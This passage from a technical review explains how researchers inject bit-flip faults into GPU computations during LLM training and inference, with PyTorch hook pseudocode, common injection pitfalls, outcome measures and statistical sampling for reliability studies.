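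Later tools adapt NVBitFI to narrower purposes. MPGemmFI limits injection to mixed-precision matrix-multiply instructions. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) extends NVBitFI to language-model inference and allows several faults in one run. A flag ensures that each fault occurs exactly once, and at the end of every run the software checks that it injected exactly the planned number of faults. Any injector should have this check, because a run in which the fault never occurred looks just like one in which the model tolerated it.

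### Which tools reach the backward pass

| Injector | Level | Sites | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFI | Framework | Operation outputs | No |
| PyTorchFI, PyTorchALFI, MRFI | Framework | Layer outputs and weights | No |
| LLMFI | Framework | Locations in a model during inference | No |
| LLM-PRISM's injector | Framework | Layer outputs, input gradients, weight gradients | Yes |
| Xia and colleagues' injector | Framework | Outputs of Transformer components and the gradients of those outputs | Yes |
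| NVBitFI | GPU instruction | Instruction results | Yes, in principle |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' injector | GPU instruction | Inputs to matrix-multiply instructions | Yes |

PyTorch also runs forward hooks during training, so the older PyTorch tools could in principle corrupt the forward pass of a training step, but they lack a way to corrupt gradients. Injecting faults into gradient computation at the GPU-instruction level needs no special support because backward computations run as kernels like any other, but the user has to work out which kernels belong to the backward pass.

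Injectors depend on software that changes quickly, and older ones become outdated. TensorFI was built around TensorFlow's fixed graphs. TensorFlow 2 runs operations immediately by default, so TensorFI's developers wrote a separate version for it. PyTorchALFI contains its own branch of PyTorchFI, so fixes to one do not automatically reach the other. Some researchers were still extending NVBitFI in 2026, but others built their own tools. For example, *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* introduces a new fault injector for the tensor-core instructions of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100.

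The three 2026 training studies in the table also used purpose-built injectors. For a new training experiment, PyTorch's hooks are the safest starting point because the PyTorch project maintains them. If the experiment needs instruction-level faults, the alternative is a small custom NVBit tool.

### Corrupting four sites in PyTorch

The pseudocode below flips one bit at each of four sites in a linear layer. An experiment would use only one of the four. The function `armed()` returns true only at the chosen training step and on the chosen device.

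```python
# For bfloat16 tensors. idx selects one element; bit runs from 0 to 14.
def flip(t, idx, bit):
    bad = t.clone()
    bad.detach().view(torch.int16)[idx] ^= 1 << bit
    return bad

# 1. Layer output
def on_output(module, args, output):
    if armed():
        return flip(output, idx, bit)
layer.register_forward_hook(on_output)

# 2. Input gradient
def on_input_grad(module, grad_input, grad_output):
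    if armed():
        return (flip(grad_input[0], idx, bit), *grad_input[1:])
layer.register_full_backward_hook(on_input_grad)

# 3. Weight gradient
def on_weight_grad(weight):
    if armed():
        weight.grad.copy_(flip(weight.grad, idx, bit))
layer.weight.register_post_accumulate_grad_hook(on_weight_grad)

# 4. Stored weight, between two training steps
with torch.no_grad():
    layer.weight.copy_(flip(layer.weight, idx, bit))
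```

The helper function treats the 16 bits of a number as an integer and flips one bit. For the layer output, it works on a copy that stays connected to PyTorch's record of the computation. The backward pass then proceeds as if no flip had occurred, which is also what happens after a hardware error.

According to PyTorch's documentation, a *full backward hook* should not modify its arguments, but it can return a new input gradient, which PyTorch will use in place of the original. The hook receives gradients only for inputs passed by position. Some language-model code passes inputs to attention by name, so the hook would have no input gradient to corrupt there. A model's first layer may not have one either, because training normally needs no gradient with respect to the data.

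The weight-gradient hook runs after PyTorch has added the new gradient to the weight's `.grad` field. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.register_post_accumulate_grad_hook*, the hook may change that field in place, but it works only on leaf tensors, which are tensors that no recorded operation produced, such as weights. Attaching it to a layer's output causes an error.

PyTorch also has a *full backward pre-hook*, which, according to its documentation, replaces the gradient with respect to a layer's output before the layer computes anything from it. A fault injected there corrupts both the layer's input gradient and its weight gradient. This matters when comparing papers, because Xia and colleagues corrupt the gradient of a component's output, while LLM-PRISM corrupts a layer's input gradient. In a simple chain, the output gradient of layer 4 is the same tensor as the input gradient of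 layer 5. A fault labelled "layer 5, input gradient" therefore damages the weight gradient of layer 4 and leaves that of layer 5 intact, whereas one labelled "layer 5, output gradient" damages the weight gradient of layer 5.

### The instruction-level injector of Altenbernd and colleagues

Altenbernd and colleagues wanted errors to arise inside the arithmetic of a training run at a rate they could control. Existing NVBit-based tools mainly supported single transient faults and permanent register faults, so they wrote their own. It targets HMMA, the GPU instruction that multiplies small blocks of 16-bit numbers and adds the products to running sums. An injection proceeds as follows:

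1. The training script decides whether the current step should contain a fault. It can switch injection on or off without stopping the run.
2. When the program launches a kernel, NVBit intercepts the launch. The injector checks whether it is the target kernel and finds the selected HMMA instructions in it.
3. Just before a selected instruction runs, inserted code flips the chosen bits of an input register. It does so only on the chosen streaming multiprocessor (SM) and lane, which is a thread's position within its warp.
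4. The instruction runs with the wrong input and adds wrong products to its sums.
5. Inserted code restores the register immediately afterwards, so that later instructions read the correct value.

Restoring the register confines each flip to one instruction, but the flip still usually affects several outputs. A common form of the instruction multiplies a 16 × 16 block by a 16 × 8 block, so one wrong element in the first block can change eight sums. These sums form a short piece of the row error described in the previous section.

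The experiments trained LLaMA-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on English web text from the C4 dataset. All runs used a single NVIDIA L40S GPU, bfloat16 and the AdamW optimizer. Each faulty run had the same random seed and data order as the fault-free run it was compared with. Without a fault, the two runs' parameters remained identical, so any difference came from the injection.

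Altenbernd and colleagues first searched for sensitive bits by corrupting one in five HMMA instructions in every kernel. They then corrupted all the HMMA instructions in one kernel at a time, still on one SM and one lane. In the 60-million-parameter model, they identified five matrix-multiplication kernels in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. This matches the 1:2 ratio expected if each forward matrix product has two corresponding products in the backward pass. For one backward kernel and one exponent bit, they also tried all 32 lanes and every fourth SM. The final loss barely varied, so using a single lane and SM probably had little effect on their results, at least for that kernel.

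The paper labels the forward-pass kernels FP₀ to FP₄ and the backward-pass kernels BP₀ to BP₉, but its text refers several times to a kernel "FP₉", which cannot exist under this scheme. The intended kernel is almost certainly BP₉, because the context is gradient corruption.

This design follows an error through real machine code fast enough to allow training, and it is the best available compromise for faults in matrix multiplication. It doesn't cover other operations or training on several GPUs, and Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully reproduce a real intermittent fault.

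### Why faults miss their target, and how to check

A good first test is to run the injector with all its hooks in place but no bits to flip. In a deterministic setup, the result should match the fault-free run exactly. If it doesn't, the injector itself is disturbing the computation. The next test is to inject one fault and check that the first tensor to differ from the fault-free run is the target. For instance, a fault in a weight gradient must leave that step's loss and all its input gradients unchanged.

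**Saved activations.** A forward fault can reach the gradients by two routes. It changes the loss and hence the gradients that flow back from it, and it may also sit in a tensor that the backward pass reads again. The linear layer from the first section shows how much the second route adds. There, W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), the correct input is x = (2, 1) and the target is (3, 7). Suppose a fault in the previous layer's output changes x₁ from 2 to 32. The output becomes (34, 95) and its gradient g becomes (31, 88). The weight gradient g xᵀ then depends on which version of x the backward pass uses:

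| Where x₁ is wrong | g | Rows of the weight gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (1, −2) | (2, 1) and (−4, −2) |
| Forward pass and saved copy | (31, 88) | (992, 31) and (2816, 88) |
| Forward pass only | (31, 88) | (62, 31) and (176, 88) |
| Saved copy only | (1, −2) | (32, 1) and (−64, −2) |

The symptom is a weight gradient much larger than the change in the loss gradient can explain. To check for this, an experimenter can log which values the backward pass reads by using PyTorch's saved-tensor hooks, which run whenever PyTorch stores a tensor for the backward pass or retrieves one.

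Some operations, such as the exponential, save their output instead of their input. A forward hook that returns a corrupted copy leaves the saved output correct, but a hook that edits the output in place may also corrupt the saved output because, as PyTorch's tutorial on saved tensors explains, the saved tensor and the original share storage.

Many training programs save memory with activation checkpointing, which discards intermediate activations after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. PyTorch's checkpointing function keeps only the inputs to the chosen part of the model. If a transient fault hits only the first computation, the recomputed x is correct, so the fault gives the third row of the table instead of the second, and the largest entry of the weight gradient is 176 instead of 2,816. If the hook fires during both computations, the result is the second row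 again, but the hook has injected two faults instead of the intended one.

The symptom is a hook that runs twice in a step, or gradients that change when checkpointing is turned off. Counting hook calls and labelling each as original or recomputed will show whether the hook ran again during recomputation. The count may differ between layers, because PyTorch by default stops recomputing once it has all the tensors it needs, and so may never reach a hook on the last layer of the checkpointed part. PyTorch's consistency check will not catch this, because by default it compares the shapes, data types and devices of the recomputed tensors but not their values.

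**Gradient accumulation.** When a batch does not fit into memory, the program splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues used batches of 512 examples for all three of their models but split them into micro-batches of 256, 32 and 16, so one training step contained 2, 16 or 32 forward and backward passes. A hook meant to fire once per step would fire 32 times in the largest model unless `armed()` also checks the micro-batch. If the hook fires only once, the fault affects half of the batch in the smallest model but only 1/32 of it in the largest, which can make large models look more robust than they are.

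The timing of the injection also matters, because the weight-gradient hook acts on the running sum. Suppose each of 16 micro-batches adds 1 to an entry and a fault multiplies the entry by 16. If the fault occurs after the first micro-batch, it changes the entry from 1 to 16, and the final sum is 31. If it occurs after the last, the final sum is 256. Logging the micro-batch number and the value before and after each flip shows when the fault occurred and how much it changed the sum.

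Mixed-precision training often keeps two copies of each weight, a 32-bit master that the optimizer updates and a 16-bit copy used in the forward and backward passes. A flip in the 16-bit copy affects computation at once but disappears when the program next refreshes that copy from the master. A flip in the master has no effect until the refresh and then persists, though if it hits one of the lowest mantissa bits, rounding to 16 bits may keep it from affecting the forward pass. A weight fault meant to be permanent may therefore vanish after one step or start a step late. Reading both copies right after injection and again after the next optimizer update shows whether this has happened. Some frameworks also accumulate weight gradients in a separate 32-bit buffer, so a flip in PyTorch's `.grad` field may never reach the optimizer.

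Software often combines several operations into one fused kernel for speed. A fused attention kernel computes the attention scores, normalises them and multiplies them by the values without writing the full table of scores to memory. This leaves no tensor of scores to corrupt, and a hook on the attention layer reaches only its final output. The experimenter may notice that the hook count for the intended operation is zero, or that an injector has no site with the right shape. The experimenter can switch to an unfused version, after confirming that its fault-free results agree with the fused version's to within rounding error. The alternative is to inject at the instruction level, but it is hard to know what each instruction is for. Altenbernd and colleagues inferred that one of their forward kernels computed the attention scores because only faults in that kernel made the scores extreme.

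**Kernels that change with model size.** NVIDIA's libraries choose a matrix-multiplication kernel according to the shapes of the matrices and the type of GPU. An injector that looks for a kernel by name may therefore find nothing in a larger model, or find a kernel with a different role. Altenbernd and colleagues had to map kernel names between models because the two larger ones launched a different set of kernels. The warning sign is an injection count of zero, or a sensitivity that suddenly moves from one stage to another. Listing the kernels in a fault-free run and matching them by order and matrix shape catches most such errors. The instruction is also worth confirming. *Syndrome Decoding* disassembled the machine code to make sure that PyTorch's 8-bit matrix multiplication used the tensor-core instruction under study.

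A GPU register has 32 bits, so it can hold two bfloat16 numbers, one in bits 0 to 15 and the other in bits 16 to 31. When Altenbernd and colleagues tested all 32 positions, flips in bits 10 and 11 raised the loss, and so did flips in bits 26 and 27, which have the same meaning in the second number. Treating the register as a single 32-bit number would make bit 14 look like a harmless mantissa bit, when it is the top exponent bit of the first number. A sensitivity pattern that repeats after 16 positions indicates that the register holds two values. An experimenter can confirm the layout by multiplying two small matrices with known entries, flipping one bit and checking which outputs change. With 8-bit formats, a register can hold four values, and the pattern repeats after eight positions.

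**Sharding across devices.** When a large model's tensors are split across GPUs, the same index can refer to different elements on different devices. If a weight matrix with 4,096 rows is spread evenly over four GPUs, row 1,500 of the full matrix is row 476 on the second GPU, counting from zero. A script that flips a bit in local row 500 on every GPU injects four faults, in rows 500, 1,524, 2,548 and 3,572 of the full matrix. Xia and colleagues avoided such duplication by injecting on only one device. Logging each fault's device and position in the full matrix will reveal a mistake.

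When each device holds a complete copy of the model, a fault's effect also depends on whether it occurs before or after gradients are averaged. A weight-gradient fault before averaging reaches every copy, as in the first section's example, while a fault on one device after averaging changes only that device's weights. If the hook fires after the framework has copied the gradient into its communication buffer, the averaged gradient may overwrite the flip. Comparing weight checksums across devices after the update, and against a fault-free run, distinguishes these cases. Weights that match across devices but differ from the fault-free run point to a fault before averaging, weights that differ across devices point to one after it, and weights that match the fault-free run point to a flip that had no effect.

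## Deciding whether an injected fault did damage

A successful injection changes at least one number, but most such changes do no harm. An experimenter judges a fault by comparing the faulty run with a fault-free run of the same computation. The judgment depends on how closely the two runs otherwise match, what the experimenter measures, and how large a difference counts as damage.

### The fault-free reference run

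In training, the reference has to match the faulty run over hundreds or thousands of steps. Both runs need the same data order and the same random seeds, which set the initial weights and any random choices during training. They also have to use the same kernels and add numbers in the same order, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each addition. In bfloat16, for example, the next number after 256 is 258, and 256 + 1 rounds to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives similar examples for 32-bit numbers.

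Zheng and colleagues found three sources of such variation in ByteDance's training jobs. Some operations, such as scatter-add, add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. Communication libraries change how they combine gradients when a network link fails or slows down. When a job moves to a different number of GPUs, it divides its work differently and may use other kernels. In one test, loss differed more between healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between healthy and defective runs on 64 GPUs. *DASH* (2026) describes the thread-order problem in the backward pass of attention, so the problem also affects experiments on gradients.

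To remove this variation, Zheng and colleagues turned on PyTorch's deterministic settings, disabled the libraries' automatic kernel selection, fixed the communication pattern, and rewrote kernels whose results depended on thread timing. Training still involved random choices, but they were the same in each repeated run. Step time changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%.

Determinism sometimes causes a much larger slowdown. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a case in which fixing the order of addition reduced matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20%. The inference kernels in that case had to give the same result at any batch size, which is a stricter requirement than repeating an identical training step. ByteDance also had engineers to write fast deterministic kernels, so a small research group that relies on PyTorch's settings alone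 will probably see a slowdown of more than 0.01%.

The reference should also run on the same GPU model as the faulty run. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that a run can repeat exactly on one GPU yet differ from an identical run on another GPU model, because the two chips may split up long sums differently. Inference experiments need similar care. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation.

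### The cost of watching a run

To see where two deterministic runs first diverge, software can compute a checksum of each tensor and compare it with the reference. Zheng and colleagues measured the cost at three levels of detail:

| Where the software checks tensors | Extra running time | What a mismatch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between devices | 4.3% | The faulty GPU |
| Each layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, in part, the kernel |
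| Each kernel | 683.9% | The GPU, the kernel and the tensor |

Checking after every kernel makes a one-hour run take almost eight hours. Heavy monitoring made two of the defective GPUs fail less often and produced NaNs that were absent from the original run.

A software injector flips its bit whatever else is running, so monitoring cannot hide an injected fault in this way. But monitoring can change the fault-free arithmetic, for example by requiring an unfused kernel, so the reference run needs the same instrumentation as the faulty run. Checking every layer for a few steps after the injection and recording only the loss from then on can limit the overhead.

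### Outcome measures

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changed output | Individual predictions or tokens | Counts harmless changes |
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers on a test set | Ignores changes that leave the chosen answer the same |
| Loss | Prediction error at each training step | Can look normal long after tensors have gone wrong |
| Perplexity | e raised to the average loss per token, usually on text kept out of training | Can hide damage to a narrow ability |
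| Gradient norm | Overall size of the gradient | Ignores its direction |
| Parameter distance | Distance between the faulty and fault-free weights | Also grows after harmless changes |
| Downstream tasks | Scores on separate tests after training | Noisy when the test is small |

Counting changed outputs is the most sensitive measure of a model's behaviour, but it overstates damage. In one of Xia and colleagues' protected runs, the final loss was within 0.00004 of the fault-free run's, yet the two models' top-ranked tokens differed at 0.9% of positions.

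Judging damage by lost accuracy allows for harmless changes, but requires a limit on how much loss to tolerate. Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, flipped random weight bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier. In the 32-bit floating-point version, 8.44% of flips were critical if the limit was a 0.5% drop in accuracy, and 8.19% if it was 10%. The limit made little difference because these flips were mostly either harmless or disastrous. In an 8-bit fixed-point version, the same change of limit cut the share from 4.22% to 0.38%, a factor of 11.

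Recording loss and gradient norm during training adds no overhead, but they miss many faults. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of tensor values by 1% or 10% and found that the loss initially differed by less than 5%, a gap that became harder to see as training continued. In their comparison of detectors, monitoring the loss caught 16% of injected faults, on average 127 steps late, and monitoring the gradient norm caught 17%, 109 steps late. Some of the missed faults may have been harmless, but a normal loss curve doesn't prove that they were.

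Parameter distance, by contrast, can be large even when a fault did no damage. Tyagi and colleagues found that weights kept moving away from the fault-free run after injection began, even in runs with a normal loss. This proves that the fault had a lasting effect, but not that the model got worse, because training can reach many sets of weights that work about equally well. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

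Downstream tests come closest to measuring what users care about. Tyagi and colleagues tested the larger of their two GPT-2 models on the Children's Book Test, in which the model fills in a missing word in a story, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which it works out what a pronoun refers to. Some faulty models with near-normal perplexity scored lower on both. However, a drop of two or three percentage points on a single 300-question test could easily be chance. At 60% accuracy, the standard error on such a test is √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 2.8 percentage points.

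### How large a difference counts as damage

Xia and colleagues use two measures to separate brief disturbances from lasting ones. If the first fault occurs at step t_f and training ends at step T, the maximum and final loss deviations are

D_max = max over t_f ≤ t ≤ T of [L_fault(t) − L_clean(t)]

D_final = L_fault(T) − L_clean(T)

The researchers then repeated the clean run several times to measure ordinary variation. E_max is the largest difference between any two clean runs at the same step, and E_final is the largest difference at the final step. The study reports the ratios D_max/E_max and D_final/E_final. For SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, E_max was 0.009299 and E_final was 0.000456. For NanoChat-GPT-124M, the values were 0.003153 and 0.000389.

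Two hypothetical faults in SmolLM2 show why both ratios are useful:

| Fault | D_max | D_max/E_max | D_final | D_final/E_final | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 5.4 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | A clear spike, then recovery |
| B | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.003 | 6.6 | No clear spike, but a lasting effect |

A ratio above one means that the faulty run's difference from the reference is larger than any difference seen between clean runs, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of clean runs. If a fault has no effect, the faulty run is equivalent to another clean run, so its final loss is equally likely to take any rank among the k + 1 losses, where k is the number of clean runs. If the reference is one of those k runs, D_final/E_final can exceed one only if the faulty run has the highest loss, which happens by chance with probability at most 1/(k + 1). That bound is one in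 five with four clean runs and one in 20 with 19.

Tyagi and colleagues use a simpler rule in LLM-PRISM, counting a run as changed if its final perplexity differs from the fault-free value of 28.54 by more than 1%. They chose 1% because repeated fault-free runs varied by up to that much. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a 1% increase in perplexity means the loss rises by ln 1.01, or about 0.01, which is 22 times E_final for SmolLM2. Fault B raises perplexity by only 0.3%, so it would count as unchanged under this rule.

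The thresholds differ partly because Tyagi and colleagues trained complete models from scratch, while Xia and colleagues followed training for fewer than 1,000 steps, which gave fault-free runs less time to drift apart. The tight threshold picks up small lasting effects, so it is better for ranking injection sites. The 1% threshold is better for deciding whether a fault matters in practice, since there is little reason to discard a model for being slightly worse than its fault-free counterpart when simply repeating the training could produce a larger difference.

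In a fully deterministic setup, clean runs with the same seed are identical, so E_final is zero and any change exceeds it. The experimenter then has to estimate ordinary variation from clean runs with different seeds, or from runs with a trivial change such as one flipped low-order mantissa bit.

Absolute perplexity differences can also mislead, because a small relative change looks large when the baseline perplexity is high. In Xia and colleagues' test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, corrupting ten elements per injection raised perplexity by 4.04 but the final loss by only 0.0172. That loss increase corresponds to a perplexity increase of about 1.7%, which implies a fault-free perplexity of roughly 230 in a model that had received very little training. The same 4.04 increase would be 14% of LLM-PRISM's baseline.

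### How many injections are enough

Suppose n independent injections cause damage k times. The estimated probability of damage is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For large n, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The margin of error is therefore

e = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/e²

Since p is unknown beforehand, the safe choice is p = 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p) at 0.25. A margin of one percentage point then requires 3.8416 × 0.25/0.0001 = 9,604 injections.

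*Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues, introduced this kind of calculation for integrated circuits. The full formula corrects for the number of possible faults, but the correction makes almost no difference when that number is large. The 60-million-parameter model from the previous section has 960 million weight bits and still needs 9,604 injections.

Doing 9,604 runs is manageable for inference, but at LLM-PRISM's 1.5 hours per training run, it would take over 14,000 hours. LLM-PRISM's 7,664 runs would have a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points if they were a random sample from a single population. But they cover two models, three number formats, three starting steps and three training phases. If divided evenly, each combination gets about 142 runs and a margin of about eight points. The overall share of damaged runs also depends on the mix of error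 rates the researchers chose to test, so it doesn't estimate the risk in a real cluster.

A fixed margin of error is of little use when damage is rare. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a 0.16% failure rate with a margin of five percentage points, where the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16%. Their method injects faults in batches and recalculates the margin from the failure rate observed so far. For a margin of 0.01 percentage points, it needed 66% fewer injections than the worst-case formula on one image classifier and 90% fewer on another.

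If no injection causes damage, the margin formula gives zero, which is wrong. The probability of seeing no damage in n injections is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true damage rate. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 injections without damage, the true rate could still be 1%. To show that fewer than one fault in 10,000 causes damage, an experimenter needs about 30,000 injections without damage.

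### Stratified and importance sampling

A random sample of the whole network can give a good estimate of the overall rate but a very poor one for a small layer. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, using ResNet-20, an image classifier with 17.2 million possible stuck-bit faults in its weights. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the sample-size formula gives 16,625 injections. Only 27 of these fall in the first layer, where the worst-case margin is about 25 percentage points.

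Stratified sampling divides the possible faults into groups, such as one group for each bit position in each layer, and samples every group separately. The overall rate is then

p̂ = Σ_h W_h p̂_h

where p̂_h is the damage rate in group h and W_h is the share of real faults expected there. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, worked out confidence limits for such estimates long before language models.

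Applying the worst-case formula to every layer and bit of ResNet-20 requires 4.9 million injections. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues reduced this to 207,837 by predicting from the weights which bits would matter and testing low-order mantissa bits less often. They checked the result by injecting all 17.2 million faults, which took 37 days. The average margin across layers was 0.08 points, compared with 1.57 for the network-wide sample.

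Importance sampling selects faults according to how much damage they seem likely to do. To recover the true damage rate, each result needs a weight equal to the fault's real probability divided by its sampling probability. For example, suppose a flip is equally likely in each of a number's 16 bits, and only flips in the top exponent bit cause damage, which they do half of the time. The true rate is 1/32, or 3.1%. An experimenter who flips the top exponent bit in half of all injections will see damage in 25% of them. Giving each of those results a weight of (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8 corrects the estimate to 3.1%.

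Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, use gradients to estimate how strongly each neuron and each bit affects a classifier's output, and sample the influential ones more often. In under 100 injections, 59.4% of the selected faults were critical, meaning they reduced accuracy by at least a chosen amount. This was up to 15 times the share that uniform sampling found. In their weight-injection tests on ResNet-18, the choice of bit mattered more than the choice of neuron. On another network, a simple rule that gave each higher bit twice the weight of the one below it beat the gradient method. Colucci and colleagues did not reweight the results, so the 59.4% measures how well the method finds critical faults and is not a failure rate.

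### Why injections in one training run are not separate trials

All these formulas assume independent trials. In inference, testing one corrupted weight on 10,000 images counts as one trial, however precisely it measures that fault's effect. In training, every injection changes the weights that later injections act on, so injections in the same run are not independent. Xia and colleagues' evaluation included 813 injection events in a continuation of 814 steps, but each such run produced only one final loss, so each run counts as one trial of lasting damage.

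Short-term outcomes, such as whether the loss jumped after each injection, give more data, but correlation between outcomes in the same run reduces the effective sample size. If each run contains m injections and outcomes within a run have correlation ρ, the standard correction divides the total number of injections by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten runs of 1,000 injections each are equivalent to about 99 independent trials.

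An experimenter can keep earlier faults from affecting later ones by reloading a saved checkpoint before each injection and then running a few steps. Xia and colleagues did something similar with 96 injections per model to test a detector. The result applies only to the checkpoints used, and a few steps won't reveal slow damage like that of fault B. If the experimenter measures damage at the end of training, each complete run counts as one sample.

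## Injecting faults during inference

A model in use holds three kinds of data that a fault can corrupt: stored weights, activations and, in a language model, the attention cache. The cache exists because each attention layer compares the current token with every earlier one, using two vectors per earlier token called a key and a value. Recomputing these vectors for each new token would be slow, so the system keeps them in memory. How long a wrong value survives depends on where it sits:

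| Corrupted data | How long the wrong value lasts | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | Until someone reloads the model | Every later response |
| Activation | One computation | One token directly, and later tokens through the cache and the generated text |
| Cached key or value | Until the system discards the cache, normally at the end of the response | Every later token in the response |

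### How far each fault spreads

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) traced single faults through a Transformer. A wrong weight corrupted the same coordinate of a layer's output for every token in the prompt. The next layer mixed the coordinates, which made its whole output tensor wrong. A wrong activation belongs to one token, so the next layer spread the error only across that token's row. The error could reach other tokens only when a later attention layer combined them, and in the paper's example a normalization layer masked it first.

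Normalization limits an error but doesn't always remove it. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries of about 1, and a fault changes one of them to 49,152. A common kind of normalization divides the vector by its root mean square, which is now about 49,152/√4,096 = 768. The wrong entry shrinks to 64, but the correct entries shrink to about 0.001, so the layer loses most of its information about that token. One damaged token among several hundred often does little harm, but a wrong weight damages them all. Gradient clipping also shrinks correct values along with wrong ones.

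For the attention cache, the arithmetic suggests some natural protection. An attention layer's output is a weighted average of the cached values,

o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where the weights aⱼ are positive and add up to 1. An error δ in the value vⱼ shifts the output by aⱼδ, which is small if the current token draws little on token j. An error in a key changes the weights aⱼ, but the output is still an average of correct values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

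Experiments in *Not All Errors Are Equal* are consistent with this. One flipped bit in the cache lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points for a flipped bit in a weight. Keys and values were about equally sensitive. The paper also reports that accuracy fell to 73.33% for faults in layer 9 of one model's cache but only to 82.50% for faults in layer 8. These figures equal 88 and 99 out of 120. If each layer had only 120 trials, chance could explain much of the gap, especially since the lowest result among the model's 32 layers would probably be well below average even if all the layers were equally sensitive.

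Fault-injection experiments usually measure the harm per response, which understates the harm from a wrong weight. Sun and colleagues flipped bits in a weight before each response and restored them afterwards, so every trial started with the original weights. In a deployed system, the wrong weight stays in use until the model is reloaded. If the fault spoils 2% of responses and the server gives 10,000 responses before the next reload, about 200 of them will be wrong.

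### Greedy choice and sampling

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. With just two candidates, A and B, it gives

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the scores. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The same fault can have different outcomes under the two methods:

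| Case | Scores of A and B | P(A) | Greedy choice | How often sampling gives a different token from the fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.0 and 1.0 | 73.1% | A | – |
| Small fault | 2.0 and 1.8 | 55.0% | A | 18.1% |
| Larger fault | 2.0 and 2.2 | 45.0% | B | 28.1% |

Greedy decoding masks the small fault because A still has the higher score. Under sampling, the fault raises the probability of B from 26.9% to 45.0%, so it sometimes changes the token. The larger fault always changes the greedy choice, but sampling still gives the original token 71.9% of the time.

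In the last column, both runs use the same random number u between 0 and 1 and choose A when u is below P(A). The small fault then changes the chosen token only when u lies between 0.550 and 0.731. If the two runs drew separate random numbers, even two fault-free runs would choose different tokens 39.3% of the time, and the experimenter could not tell the effect of a fault from ordinary variation.

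When the fault is in a weight, small shifts add up over a response. If a fault gives each token a 1% chance of changing, a 200-token response has only a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of staying the same. The changed response may be just as good, though.

Sun and colleagues and *Not All Errors Are Equal* both turned sampling off to make their runs repeatable, so their results don't directly describe products that sample. Sun and colleagues also tested beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the one with the highest overall probability. For models fine-tuned for translation or summarization, beam search lost less quality to activation faults than greedy decoding did, because a faulty token can lower a candidate's overall probability, so that another candidate is chosen. Two beams gave about as much protection as six.

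### What the early studies found

Early fault-injection studies covered only inference, usually because developers train a model once but run it many times. Chen and colleagues gave this reason for TensorFI, and Sun and colleagues still gave much the same one in 2025. TensorFI's fault model also left out faults in stored weights.

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) injected faults into image classifiers and found that the outcome depended on the number format, the position of the flipped bit and the type of layer. Flips in high-order bits caused nearly all the wrong classifications. Formats with a much wider range than the network needed were more vulnerable. Normalization layers reduced the damage from faults in the layers before them.

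*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) found that fault tolerance varied by orders of magnitude between models and types of layer. BinFI, a 2019 method from the group behind TensorFI, reduced the number of trials needed to find critical bits, which cause a misclassification when flipped. A larger error in the same place usually does at least as much harm as a smaller one, so if flipping one bit causes a misclassification, flipping a higher bit probably will too. A binary search can therefore find the boundary between harmless and critical bits, taking four or five trials for a 16-bit number instead of 16. BinFI found over 99% of the critical bits in its test programs.

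Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, compared the effects of faults in different operations of a network that recognises traffic signs. Faults in additions did more damage than faults in multiplications, although the network contained fewer additions. This is probably because the last step of the activation function was an addition, so an error there went straight into the layer's output. In a second, 12-layer classifier, the last layer was the most sensitive to faults. Both results suggest that the harm depends less on the kind of arithmetic than on how much computation remains to dampen the error.

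### Campaigns on language models

An early study of language models, by Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023), concluded that they were quite resilient to transient faults. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the study covered models of 38.9 million to 222.9 million parameters, used ten inputs per dataset, and compared outputs by exact word matching and a similarity score. Later campaigns used larger models and more demanding tasks:

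| Campaign | Models | Injected fault | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
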